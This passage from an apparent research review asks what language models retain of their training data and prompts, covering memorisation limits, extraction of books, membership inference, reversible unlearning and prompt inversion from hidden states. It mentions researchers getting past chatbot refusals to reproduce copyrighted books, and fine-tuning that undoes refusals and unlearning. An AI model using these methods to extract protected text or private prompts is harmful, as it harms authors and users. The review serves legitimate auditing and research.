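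Compression also depended on layer width. On MNIST, a ReLU network whose hidden layers narrowed from 16 neurons to 2 had small compression phases and reached only about 90% accuracy. A network with four hidden layers of 10 neurons and a small convolutional network both reached about 95% or more. Their hidden layers kept essentially all the information about which image they had received, even at 8-bit precision. Ten neurons with 256 possible values each have 2⁸⁰ possible states, far more than needed to give every image its own state.

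Geiger describes experiments on two other kinds of network that allow exact or nearly exact measurement, and their results differ. Raj and colleagues used networks whose weights and activations were all +1 or −1, and found that the layers gained information about the label and lost information about the input at the same time. Nguyen and Choi used neurons that switch on at random, with a probability set by their inputs, and found that information about the input rose throughout training, even when the training objective explicitly encouraged compression. Neither kind of network had a separate compression phase after fitting.

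More recent work has extended the noisy-network method and proposed new quantities to measure. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2024), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, applied the method to a larger convolutional network. They first reduced the activations to fewer dimensions to make the estimate feasible.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, reformulated the theory in terms of synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. With their measure, they found compression phases in many kinds of network, including ReLU networks for which the standard analysis finds none. But this measure differs from I(X;T), so a fall in it does not show that a network has lost information about its input.

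### Do higher layers give up prediction for compression?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also placed successive layers at different points on the optimal curve, with higher layers compressing the input more but losing some information about the label. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that this trade-off cannot occur across the layers of a classifier that gets every example right, as classifiers often do on their training data.

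If a network's answer is always correct, its last hidden layer must contain all the information about the label. By the data processing inequality, every earlier layer must contain it too. All the layers therefore have the same I(T;Y) and can differ only in how much other information they contain about the input. This result did not apply to the 2017 task because its labels were slightly random. When labels are almost a function of the input, the result still holds approximately, and only a small trade-off between compression and prediction is possible.

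This is one of three caveats that Kolchinsky and colleagues raise for tasks where each input has a single correct label. The others are that a copy of the label is the best solution for a wide range of β, and that every point on the curve has trivial solutions. To reach the intermediate points, they changed the objective to penalise the square of I(X;T). On MNIST, a stronger penalty made the network merge whole classes of digits.

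Which digits the network merged was largely arbitrary. In one run, it kept the 1s and the 7s separate and put the other eight digits in a single cluster. Other runs with the same penalty grouped the digits differently, because most groupings of the same sizes score about equally well. So even when developers train a network to compress, an auditor may be unable to predict which distinctions will survive.

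### Does good performance require compression?

The 2017 theory also held that compression explains why networks perform well on new inputs, and that the randomness in stochastic gradient descent causes compression. Saxe and colleagues tested the second claim by computing each update from the entire training set, which removes the randomness. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before. In ReLU networks, the gradients changed as the theory predicted, from a strong average direction to mostly variation, but the networks did not compress.

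They also found that compression and good performance on new data could each occur without the other. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed while it overfitted, meaning that it did better on its training examples than on new ones. Linear networks did not compress, but some performed well on new data while others overfitted badly. Similarly, Goldfeld and colleagues restricted the weights of their noisy tanh network so that few neurons reached the flat parts of the function. Compression almost vanished, and accuracy on new inputs was 98%, compared with 97% without the restriction.

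The clearest evidence that a network can do without compression comes from one that cannot discard anything until its final stage. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier out of reversible steps. Each step splits the activations into two halves, a and b, and calculates

new a = b
new b = a + F(b)

where F is a small stack of ordinary layers. To undo the step, one reads off b from the new a, calculates F(b) again and subtracts it from the new b. F itself does not have to be reversible. Between some steps, the network also rearranges the activations, which is easy to reverse.

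The network averages over positions in the image and reduces the result to scores for 1,000 classes only after the last convolutional layer. Jacobsen and colleagues ran the network backwards from that layer and recovered ImageNet images with a relative error of about 3 in a million, close to the limits of the computer's arithmetic.

The classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 24.7%, the same as that of ResNet-50, a standard network, but it had 181 million parameters to ResNet-50's 26 million. A version with 29 million parameters had an error rate of 26.7%. Jacobsen and colleagues think more tuning would narrow this gap. Their results show that a network can perform well on a large task without losing information in its convolutional layers, but not that a reversible network can match an ordinary one of the same size.

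Limiting information can still help. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's average loss on new data and on its training examples. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the main part of the bound is

√( [I(X;T|Y) + I(encoder; training data)] / n )

Here n is the number of training examples, and the encoder is the part of the network that computes T. The first term, I(X;T|Y), is the surplus, the bits T holds about the input beyond those about the label. The second term measures how much the encoder depends on the particular examples in its training set. A bound without this term fails because an encoder can overfit its training data and still produce a compact representation.

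Kawaguchi and colleagues say that controlling this information is one way to control error, but not a necessary one. Their result is compatible with i-RevNet because a large surplus makes the upper bound weak, and a weak upper bound does not imply a large gap.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared several measures with the gap in loss between training and test data. Information about the input correlated with the gap at 0.72, and the best measure that included the encoder term correlated at 0.85. Networks that compressed more therefore tended to generalise better. But the researchers added noise to the activations purely to measure information, so the figures partly reflect clustering, and a correlation cannot show whether either causes the other.

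The surplus also limits how much an auditor can learn from a layer about an audit question, beyond what the label reveals. If a developer actually reduces the surplus to improve performance, for example by adding noise while the network runs, this lowers the maximum amount of information an auditor can recover from that layer.

### Small details and erased details

Most of these experiments measured total information about the input, which can move in the opposite direction from the information an auditor wants. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on a task with 100 inputs, only 30 of which affected the answer. The layer's total information about the input did not fall, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell while the network was still learning from the other 30. If an applicant's postcode were among the irrelevant inputs, a plot of total information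 would not show that the layer was losing information about it.

Even this fall depended on noise that Saxe and colleagues added for the calculation. The network had reduced the influence of the irrelevant inputs enough for the noise to hide them, but the network itself ran without that noise. In exact arithmetic, a tiny but nonzero influence can still be recovered.

i-RevNet gives an idea of how small such details can become. For a typical image, Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly the final activations respond to small changes in the pixels. The image has about 150,000 independent directions of change, and 10,000 of them accounted for 97% of the total response, measured by its square. Changes in the other directions leave only faint traces in the activations. The reverse calculation recovers them anyway, because it uses the exact inverse of each step. Someone who tried to reconstruct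 the image by approximation would find those details much harder to recover.

A small difference between activations can survive or be erased depending on how the network runs and how its activations are stored. Suppose the two applicants with activations of 0.9991 and 0.9996 were both approved but come from different postcodes, and only this neuron shows the difference. At full precision, an auditor who knows what to look for can separate them. Saving the activations to two decimal places turns both into 1.00, which erases the difference. An 8-bit network would normally erase it during the run, and Lorenzen and colleagues note that low-precision networks are common on mobile devices.

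The experiments give little reason to assume that the hidden layers of an ordinary full-precision network have erased the answer to an audit question. If an auditor looks for an attribute with a coarse method and finds nothing, the attribute may be too faint for that method to detect. However, Lorenzen and colleagues found compression in the output layer in every experiment. An auditor who needs details that the task does not use should therefore ask for hidden activations at the full precision the network used.

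## What do a language model's weights keep of its training data?

A language model's weights take up far less space than its training text, so training must lose most of the detail in that text. This loss limits how much an auditor can learn from the finished model about the documents its developer used.

### Training as lossy compression

The experiments on small classifiers left open whether language models go through a compression phase. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) report that many do. They describe training as lossy compression that keeps what helps the model predict text.

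Binning every neuron separately would take too much memory in a large model, so they used a cheaper method called soft entropy:

1. Run 10,000 samples of web text through the model and collect the hidden state at every token position in every layer.
2. Rescale each hidden state to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its size.
3. Pick 100 random directions as reference points.
4. Measure how closely the hidden state points towards each reference point, and use softmax to turn the 100 results into shares that add up to 1.
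5. Average the shares over all the hidden states in a layer and calculate the entropy of the result. It is high if the hidden states point in many directions and low if they bunch together.
6. Do the same for only those hidden states that share an input, such as the token "bank". The average drop in entropy from knowing the input is the estimate of I(X;T).

Ideally, the input X would be all the text before a given point, and the target Y all the text after it. But almost every long stretch of text occurs only once, so there are no repeats to average over. Conklin and colleagues therefore use only the last one to four tokens for X and the same number of following tokens for Y. In "The mother of the singer of", the one-token version groups the final hidden state with those for every other "of" in the sample, while the three-token version groups it only with those for other occurrences of "the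 singer of".

They then divide one estimate by the other:

I(T;Y) / I(X;T)

Conklin and colleagues write Z for the representation, called T here. The data processing inequality means the true ratio cannot exceed 1. At a ratio of 1, all the information the hidden states hold about the input is also information about what comes next. They call a model with a ratio near 1 optimally compressed, but this is a looser standard than lying on the information bottleneck's optimal curve. They could compute that curve only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens.

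The main model studied was OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, whose developers released copies saved at intervals during training. Its training followed the two phases of the 2017 theory. The hidden states first gained information about the next token. Then, as the model's predictions began to improve more slowly, they lost information about the current token but kept what they had about the next one. This second phase lasted for most of training. With contexts of three or four tokens, both amounts of information fell in the second phase, and the ratio ended closer to 1.

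The 32-billion-parameter version did much the same, but the 1-billion version completed only the first phase. Its ratio then wavered and drifted slowly away from 1. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity. The amount of data seems to matter too. In the older Pythia family, which trained on about 300 billion tokens rather than trillions, a 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, but a 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training.

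Across 47 open models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. Information about the next token alone had almost no correlation with the scores (0.08), so the better models were distinguished by holding less other information about the current token. The ratio did not predict scores on the one benchmark for following instructions.

These measurements describe how a model arranges its hidden states while it processes text. As with binning, the estimate can fall without any information being lost. The estimate also can't show which training documents someone could recover from the weights. A model might have memorized a whole novel, and this would barely change an average over 10,000 samples of web text.

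### How many bits fit in the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model memorises of particular texts. If a model gives a text probability p, an ideal code based on that model can store the text in −log₂ p bits. Their measure of memorisation is how many bits shorter this code is under the trained model than under a reference model. The reference model accounts for general knowledge, such as how to add, which can let a model predict a sum correctly even if it never saw that sum in training.

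"How much do language models memorize?" measured the limit on memorisation by training small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. The models had 100,000 to 20 million parameters and were trained on larger and larger sets of these strings. The total number of bits memorised rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

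Suppose the same figure holds for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of one of Meta's Llama 3 models. Its capacity is

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 GB

With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token's identifier takes 17 bits, so the raw training data comes to

15 trillion × 17 bits ≈ 32 TB

That is nearly 9,000 times the capacity. The true gap is smaller because text is predictable and can be compressed. If a good compressor needed 3 bits per token, the data would shrink to about 5.6 TB, still about 1,600 times the capacity. On average, the weights have room for one memorised bit per 520 tokens of training text.

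Later estimates of capacity vary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on a different family of small models and got only 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an existing model, and found that one of them stored at least 2 bits per parameter.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that a model can store a fixed number of bits per parameter. They trained one-layer models on random facts such as (Paris, capital of, France), tuned the training much more thoroughly than earlier studies had, and showed the models each fact up to 40,000 times. The width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, over a range of 45 to 49,920 facts. Basareh and colleagues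 think earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned too little.

But this result leaves out the table of token vectors, which grew with the number of facts. However well a model is trained, a weight stored in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits, so the 8-billion-parameter model can hold at most 16 GB. On any of these estimates, the weights cannot contain most of the training text word for word.

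### Some books survive nearly whole

The limit applies to the total, and a model can use much more of it on some texts than on others. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters. At one byte per character, 3.6 GB would hold about 13,000 books of that length, so there is room to memorise some books completely.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time. At each step they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a probability of at least 0.1% as memorisation, which requires an average of about 87% per token. As a check, they ran the procedure on a novel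 published after the models' training. Apart from its copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

Llama 3.1 70B memorised only about 0.6% of passages from Books3, and less than 2% of most of the books tested, but it memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. For two books, the table shows the share of the text in passages that a model would reproduce at least once in 100 tries. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of his books.

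| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models were trained on Books3. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a near-perfect copy of the whole book.

Repetition probably explains much of the difference, since passages from popular books appear all over the internet. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models need to see a sequence fewer times to memorise it, and that large ones can memorise it after seeing it once.

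Commercial chatbots can also hold most of a book's text, although their developers train them not to recite it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 to continue *Harry Potter* from its opening, and recovered 76.8% and 70.3% of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers got around the refusals, Claude produced 95.8% of the book and GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%, stopping at the end of the first chapter. These percentages count only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

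A model's refusal to reproduce a text is weak evidence about what its weights contain. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial models (trained them a little further) to expand plot summaries into full text. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7% of each test book, in fragments of at most 26 words. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced an average of 49% of books by other authors. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, so learning to expand summaries was not enough to cause the increase.

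The 49% needs careful interpretation because it counts runs of as few as five matching words, and about three quarters of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words. Longer matches are harder to attribute to chance, and matching passages of more than 50 words in GPT-4o's output covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

Liu and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The original had memorised a great deal of its training data, but the version trained to follow instructions reproduced almost none of it. After fine-tuning, that second version reproduced most of the memorised data.

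### Was this document in the training data?

Most documents leave fainter traces in a model's weights than *Harry Potter* does, which makes it harder for an auditor to tell whether a developer used them. Membership inference usually relies on the fact that a model predicts text slightly better if it has trained on it. This is difficult because some text is easy to predict even if the model hasn't trained on it.

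Researchers evaluate these tests by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen document the model never saw. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The strongest tests correct for text that is easy to predict by training many reference models, some with the document and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well this can work. When the target model was trained on its data only once, as is common for large models, the AUC was at most 0.699. For the largest model, with a billion parameters, it was 0.553. Training on each document twice raised the AUC for one small model from 0.620 to 0.744. An auditor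 could hardly afford to run such a test on a leading commercial model, since each test used 128 reference models the same size as the target.

Tests that need less compute do no better. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compared existing detection methods on OLMo 2, using training and non-training documents matched for similarity. The best method reached an AUC of 0.68, and curated maths data was the easiest to detect. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), one method identified 2.5 times as many training documents as chance would on a 70-million-parameter model, but its advantage shrank on larger models.

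Earlier papers reported much higher scores. *Excess Separability* (2026) attributes most of these scores to the choice of test documents. Researchers often compared training documents with ones written after the model's training ended, and a classifier can tell the two groups apart by their content without using the model.

The weak results are roughly what the capacity figures suggest. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts how well a simple membership test works from a model's capacity and the size of its dataset. The predicted success rate falls to chance once a model has trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter model above trained on 1,875. They checked the formula on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. It describes the average document, so a model could still memorise a few books in full.

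An auditor has a better chance with a collection of documents than with one. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the two as separate questions, and gives the example of a publisher who suspects that a developer used its journals. Suppose that a test has an AUC of only 0.55, and that scores follow bell curves. Training documents then score about 0.18 standard deviations higher on average, which is useless for judging one article. But if the publisher compares 1,000 articles with 1,000 similar ones that the developer certainly didn't use, the averages should differ by about four standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. Finding similar enough articles is the hard part, because any other difference between the two groups could produce the same result.

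If an auditor can extract a long, distinctive passage from a model, that passage was almost certainly in the training data, whether it came from the book itself or from a copy elsewhere. Failure to extract a passage is very weak evidence that it was absent. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a document and how well their membership test worked on it, so an auditor has reason to try both.

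### Does deliberate removal erase knowledge?

Developers sometimes want a trained model to lose specific knowledge, for example because it is dangerous or someone has made a privacy request. Retraining from scratch without the data is expensive, so researchers developed "unlearning" methods that adjust the existing weights instead. If these methods worked fully, they would also remove evidence that an auditor might want.

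*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) applied one such method to Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on the targeted material fell from 78.9% to zero. Special prompts, examples in the prompt and reducing the precision of the weights all failed to bring the knowledge back, but brief retraining restored accuracy to 78.2%.

Retraining a model on the forgotten material may simply teach it again, so a stronger test is to retrain it on something else. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) did this with models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. Retraining on a small number of examples from one field restored the forgotten knowledge in the other. The examples could hardly have taught the models the answers, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore it, but *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning,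 describes studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data was enough to restore forgotten knowledge.

Newer unlearning methods have the same weakness. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored well on standard tests of forgetting but did worse after a single pass of retraining on the forgotten data. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained several unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two that had kept their general abilities regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten topics. Some others regained little, but only because unlearning had badly damaged their general abilities.

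Current methods for removing knowledge from a model mostly make that knowledge hard to reach. An auditor who can fine-tune the model may therefore still find traces of the training data after an attempt to remove them, but one who can only send prompts could easily conclude that the knowledge is gone.

### What an auditor can learn without the dataset

An auditor who has only the weights can show that a model was trained on a text if the model has memorised it, and can sometimes show that the developer used a given large collection of texts. Auditors may also become able to estimate the broad make-up of the training data. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes a network that takes another model's weights as input and predicts the mixture of sources it was trained on, though so far only for small models built for the purpose.

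An auditor usually cannot tell from the weights whether the training data included a single copy of an ordinary document. Proving that a document was absent is even harder, because a model that fails to reproduce a text may have been trained on it and retained almost nothing. To answer these questions, the auditor needs to search the saved dataset for the document.

An auditor with the dataset can also search for the source of something a model wrote. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for models with open training data. It finds the longest stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training text, then retrieves the documents that contain them, ranked by relevance. To search trillions of tokens quickly, it uses an index that lists every position in the dataset, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Looking up a phrase is then like looking up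 a word in a dictionary, and doubling the dataset adds only about one step to the search.

Small changes to a text break exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. Each new name cut the match short, and the remaining fragments appeared in so many files that the true source no longer ranked first. Even an exact match only identifies a document that contains the words. The model may have learned them from another copy, or put together a common phrase without having memorised it.

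## Can the exact input be recovered from a language model's hidden states?

A language model's hidden states can preserve every word of the prompt it is processing, even though its weights lose most of its training text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under idealised conditions, different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the model and its hidden states at every token position.

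### The injectivity theorem

The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chatbots, in which each position draws only on its own token and earlier ones. Such a model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is huge but finite. Let r(s) be the final-layer hidden state at the last token of prompt s. Then, with probability 1,

r(s) ≠ r(s′) for every pair of different prompts s and s′

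The probability refers to the random weights that training starts from. If two prompts did share a state, that would be a collision.

Without collisions, someone with unlimited computing power could work out the prompt X from the last-token state T alone. The data processing inequality then applies in both directions, so for any fact Z,

I(Z;T) = I(Z;X)

If the bank in the earlier example used a language model and included the applicant's postcode in the prompt, the last-token state would hold all 2 bits of information about the postcode, even if the model only had to answer "approve" or "refuse".

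This is surprising because several steps inside a transformer merge different vectors. For example, layer normalisation subtracts a vector's average from each of its numbers, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) give the same result. But two prompts collide only if they produce vectors that one of these steps merges. The prompts form a finite set of points in a continuous space, and the proof shows that such a collision has probability zero.

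### Why almost no weights cause a collision

Take two different prompts, and let θ stand for all the model's weights. Nikolaou and colleagues study the squared distance between the two last-token states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²

The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. The network consists of additions, multiplications, exponentials and similar operations, so h is a real-analytic function, meaning that near any point a power series gives its exact value. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area.

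Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and two prompts give the states θ and θ². The two states are equal only at θ = 0 and θ = 1, and a θ drawn at random from a bell curve centered at 0 has probability zero of being either value. With a function that is not real-analytic, such as ReLU, collisions can have positive probability. If the states are ReLU(θ) and ReLU(2θ), both are 0 for every negative θ, so half of all draws cause a collision.

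The proof needs only one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off all the layers, so that the final state is the vector the model started with at that position, and choose different starting vectors for the two prompts. If the prompts differ only earlier on, they set one attention head to carry information from the first mismatch to the last position. The weight settings that make a given pair of prompts collide therefore have measure zero. Because there are finitely many pairs, the settings that make any pair collide also have measure zero.

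The last part of the proof deals with training. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by the rule

new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

where L is the loss and η is the step size. In principle, a step could push many different weight settings onto the same point. With a loss of θ²/2 and a step size of 1, every θ would go to 0 at once. With a step size of ½, each θ would only halve, and different values would stay different.

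Nikolaou and colleagues show that for a transformer, such squashing is confined to exceptional settings. They use a determinant that measures how much a step expands or shrinks a small region of weight settings. When all the weights are zero, it equals

(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d

Here d is the width of the hidden state, and w is the difference between the uniform distribution over tokens and the correct probabilities. The length of w is below 1, so the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. Because the determinant is real-analytic and not zero everywhere, it can be zero only on a set of measure zero. A training step therefore cannot move a region with positive volume into the collision set. The same argument applies to any finite number of steps and any choice of training batches.

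### Does the proof cover real models?

Real models meet some of the theorem's conditions better than others.

| The proof assumes | In practice |
|---|---|
| Smooth activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU | All 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use them |
| All starting weights come from a continuous random distribution | Developers usually set some weights to exactly 0 or 1 |
| Gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1 | Most developers use Adam or a similar method, often with limits on the size of each gradient |
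| Exact real numbers | Computers round weights and activations, often to 16 bits |

An engineer could also build a model that has collisions. If two tokens have exactly the same starting vector, swapping one for the other doesn't change any hidden state. The model could also fail to distinguish two positions in the text if they had identical position vectors and the other weights suppressed every other sign of order. Random starting weights followed by ordinary training would produce these coincidences with probability zero.

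von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to every layer and to any training method that never squashes a region of weights onto a set of measure zero. He argues that Adam qualifies if the running averages it keeps count as extra variables alongside the weights. This argument has a gap, because Adam normally starts those averages at exactly zero instead of drawing them from a continuous distribution. von Strauss also excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are common in the training of large models. These gaps are no reason to expect collisions, but they mean that the theorem does not strictly apply to most commercial models.

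Rounding is a more basic problem, because a computer can represent only finitely many settings of the weights, and any finite set has measure zero. The proof therefore cannot rule out collisions at some of those settings.

Rounding forces some long prompts to share the same last-token state. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token of an arbitrary prompt needs about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states. Most of those prompts would be gibberish, and the chance that two given documents share a state could still be tiny. This limit does not apply to the states at all positions together, because each new token adds another 4,096 numbers.

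### The search for collisions

The theorem does not settle the question for real models, so much of the evidence comes from experiments. Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two collections of mostly web text and a set of Python code. They compared the last-token states of all pairs of prompts, about 5 billion, in models including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, and found no collisions at any layer they checked.

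Two prompts counted as a collision if their hidden states were within a distance of 0.000001. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. The closest pairs examined were near-duplicates, typically code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

Random sampling could miss rare collisions, so they also searched where collisions seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to each one, and compared all the continuations of the same prompt. Gemma 3 1B's vocabulary allows about 34 billion pairs of tokens, so ten prompts gave more than 343 billion comparisons. They again found no collisions. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible prompts and compared only prompts that differ in their last token.

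Another test is closer to what an auditor needs because it checks whether hidden states keep details that don't affect the answer. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 different 50-token Wikipedia passages and ended each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is always "dog", so a minimal representation for predicting it would be the same for all 10,000 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two final states were still 6.2 apart.

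### How SipIt reads a prompt back

SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt one token at a time. It needs the model's weights up to some layer and that layer's hidden states at every position. Later tokens cannot affect earlier states, so the first state depends only on the first token, the second on the first two, and so on.

Suppose the vocabulary is just a, b and c, and an auditor has two saved states, (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.1), from an unknown prompt. The auditor runs each candidate token through the model and compares the state at the newest position with the saved one.

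| Position | Candidate text | Computed state | Saved state | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.7) | Yes |
| 1 | b | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.7) | No |
| 1 | c | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.7) | No |
| 2 | a a | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.1) | No |
| 2 | a b | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.1) | Yes |
| 2 | a c | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.1) | No |

SipIt tests vocabulary tokens at each position in the prompt and moves to the next position as soon as it finds a match. The number of tests is therefore at most the prompt's length times the vocabulary size. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that is at most about a million tests, even though there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

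SipIt also avoids trying most of the vocabulary. It temporarily replaces the unknown token's starting vector with one it can adjust freely, and uses the gradient to move this vector to bring the computed state closer to the saved one. It then tries the real tokens nearest to the adjusted vector. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, it tried less than 0.25% of the vocabulary on average.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 random strings of tokens. SipIt recovered every token of every prompt, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt. An older method, adapted from work on designing prompts, recovered none of the prompts. SipIt also succeeded on 150 prompts of 100 tokens each, a third of them random strings, so it works even when the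 text is not predictable or familiar to the model.

All these recoveries used the states at every position. An auditor who has only the last state can't confirm the tokens one at a time, because that state depends on all of them at once. The theorem implies that only the right prompt matches the state, but a plain search would have to try whole prompts, up to 10⁹⁴ in the GPT-2 example. Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for this case to future work. A system that saves only last-token states may therefore preserve the prompt in principle without giving an auditor a practical way to read it.

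### Rounding and noise

Saved states are rarely perfect copies, so recovery depends on how far apart the states produced by different tokens are. The margin at a position is the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce there. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt still finds the right token if the error in each saved state is less than half the margin. A larger error could move the saved state closer to a wrong token's state.

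One experiment estimated margins in GPT-2 Small by adding 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts. The smallest distance between the resulting hidden states averaged 1.85 in the first layer and 4.64 in the last. SipIt could typically tolerate an error of about half that distance, or 0.9 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last. The real limits are lower, because the full vocabulary has about 50 times as many tokens, and some of them will produce hidden states that are closer together.

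Rounding the activations is one source of error. If the rounded values are δ apart, each number moves by at most δ/2, and a state with d numbers moves by at most √d · δ/2. Von Strauss uses this to show that rounding cannot cause a collision within a set of prompts as long as

δ < m / √d

where m is the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in the set. For a state of 4,096 numbers, the steps must be smaller than 1/64 of that distance. This is a cautious rule, and coarser rounding may also be safe.

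He tested it on Llama 3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from a pool of 100,000 film reviews and web texts. He ran each model normally, saved the last-token states and then rounded them. No two prompts collided at the original 16-bit precision or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

The size of the rounding steps partly explains these collisions. Von Strauss set it for each layer according to that layer's largest activation. If that activation is 30, neighbouring values at 4 bits are 4 apart, and everything between −2 and 2 becomes 0. At 8 bits, they are only about 0.24 apart. He notes that a few extreme activations can make the steps needlessly coarse, so a better 4-bit format might keep more prompts distinct.

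Rounding the weights changes the function the model computes, but the model can still calculate its activations at higher precision. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, and the smallest distances between final states were larger than before rounding. SipIt also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts they tried on each of two models with 4-bit weights. An auditor should therefore ask about the precision of the saved activations as well as the model's. In von Strauss's tests, all the sampled prompts remained distinct when the states were rounded to eight bits, but he did not try to recover the text from the rounded states.

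### When a reader fails

A method can fail to recover a prompt even when the states contain all of it. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*) tried a different way of inverting GPT-2 Small, again using the states at every position. Their method adjusts a free vector until the computed state is close to the saved one and only then looks for a real token nearby, whereas SipIt checks real tokens throughout the search.

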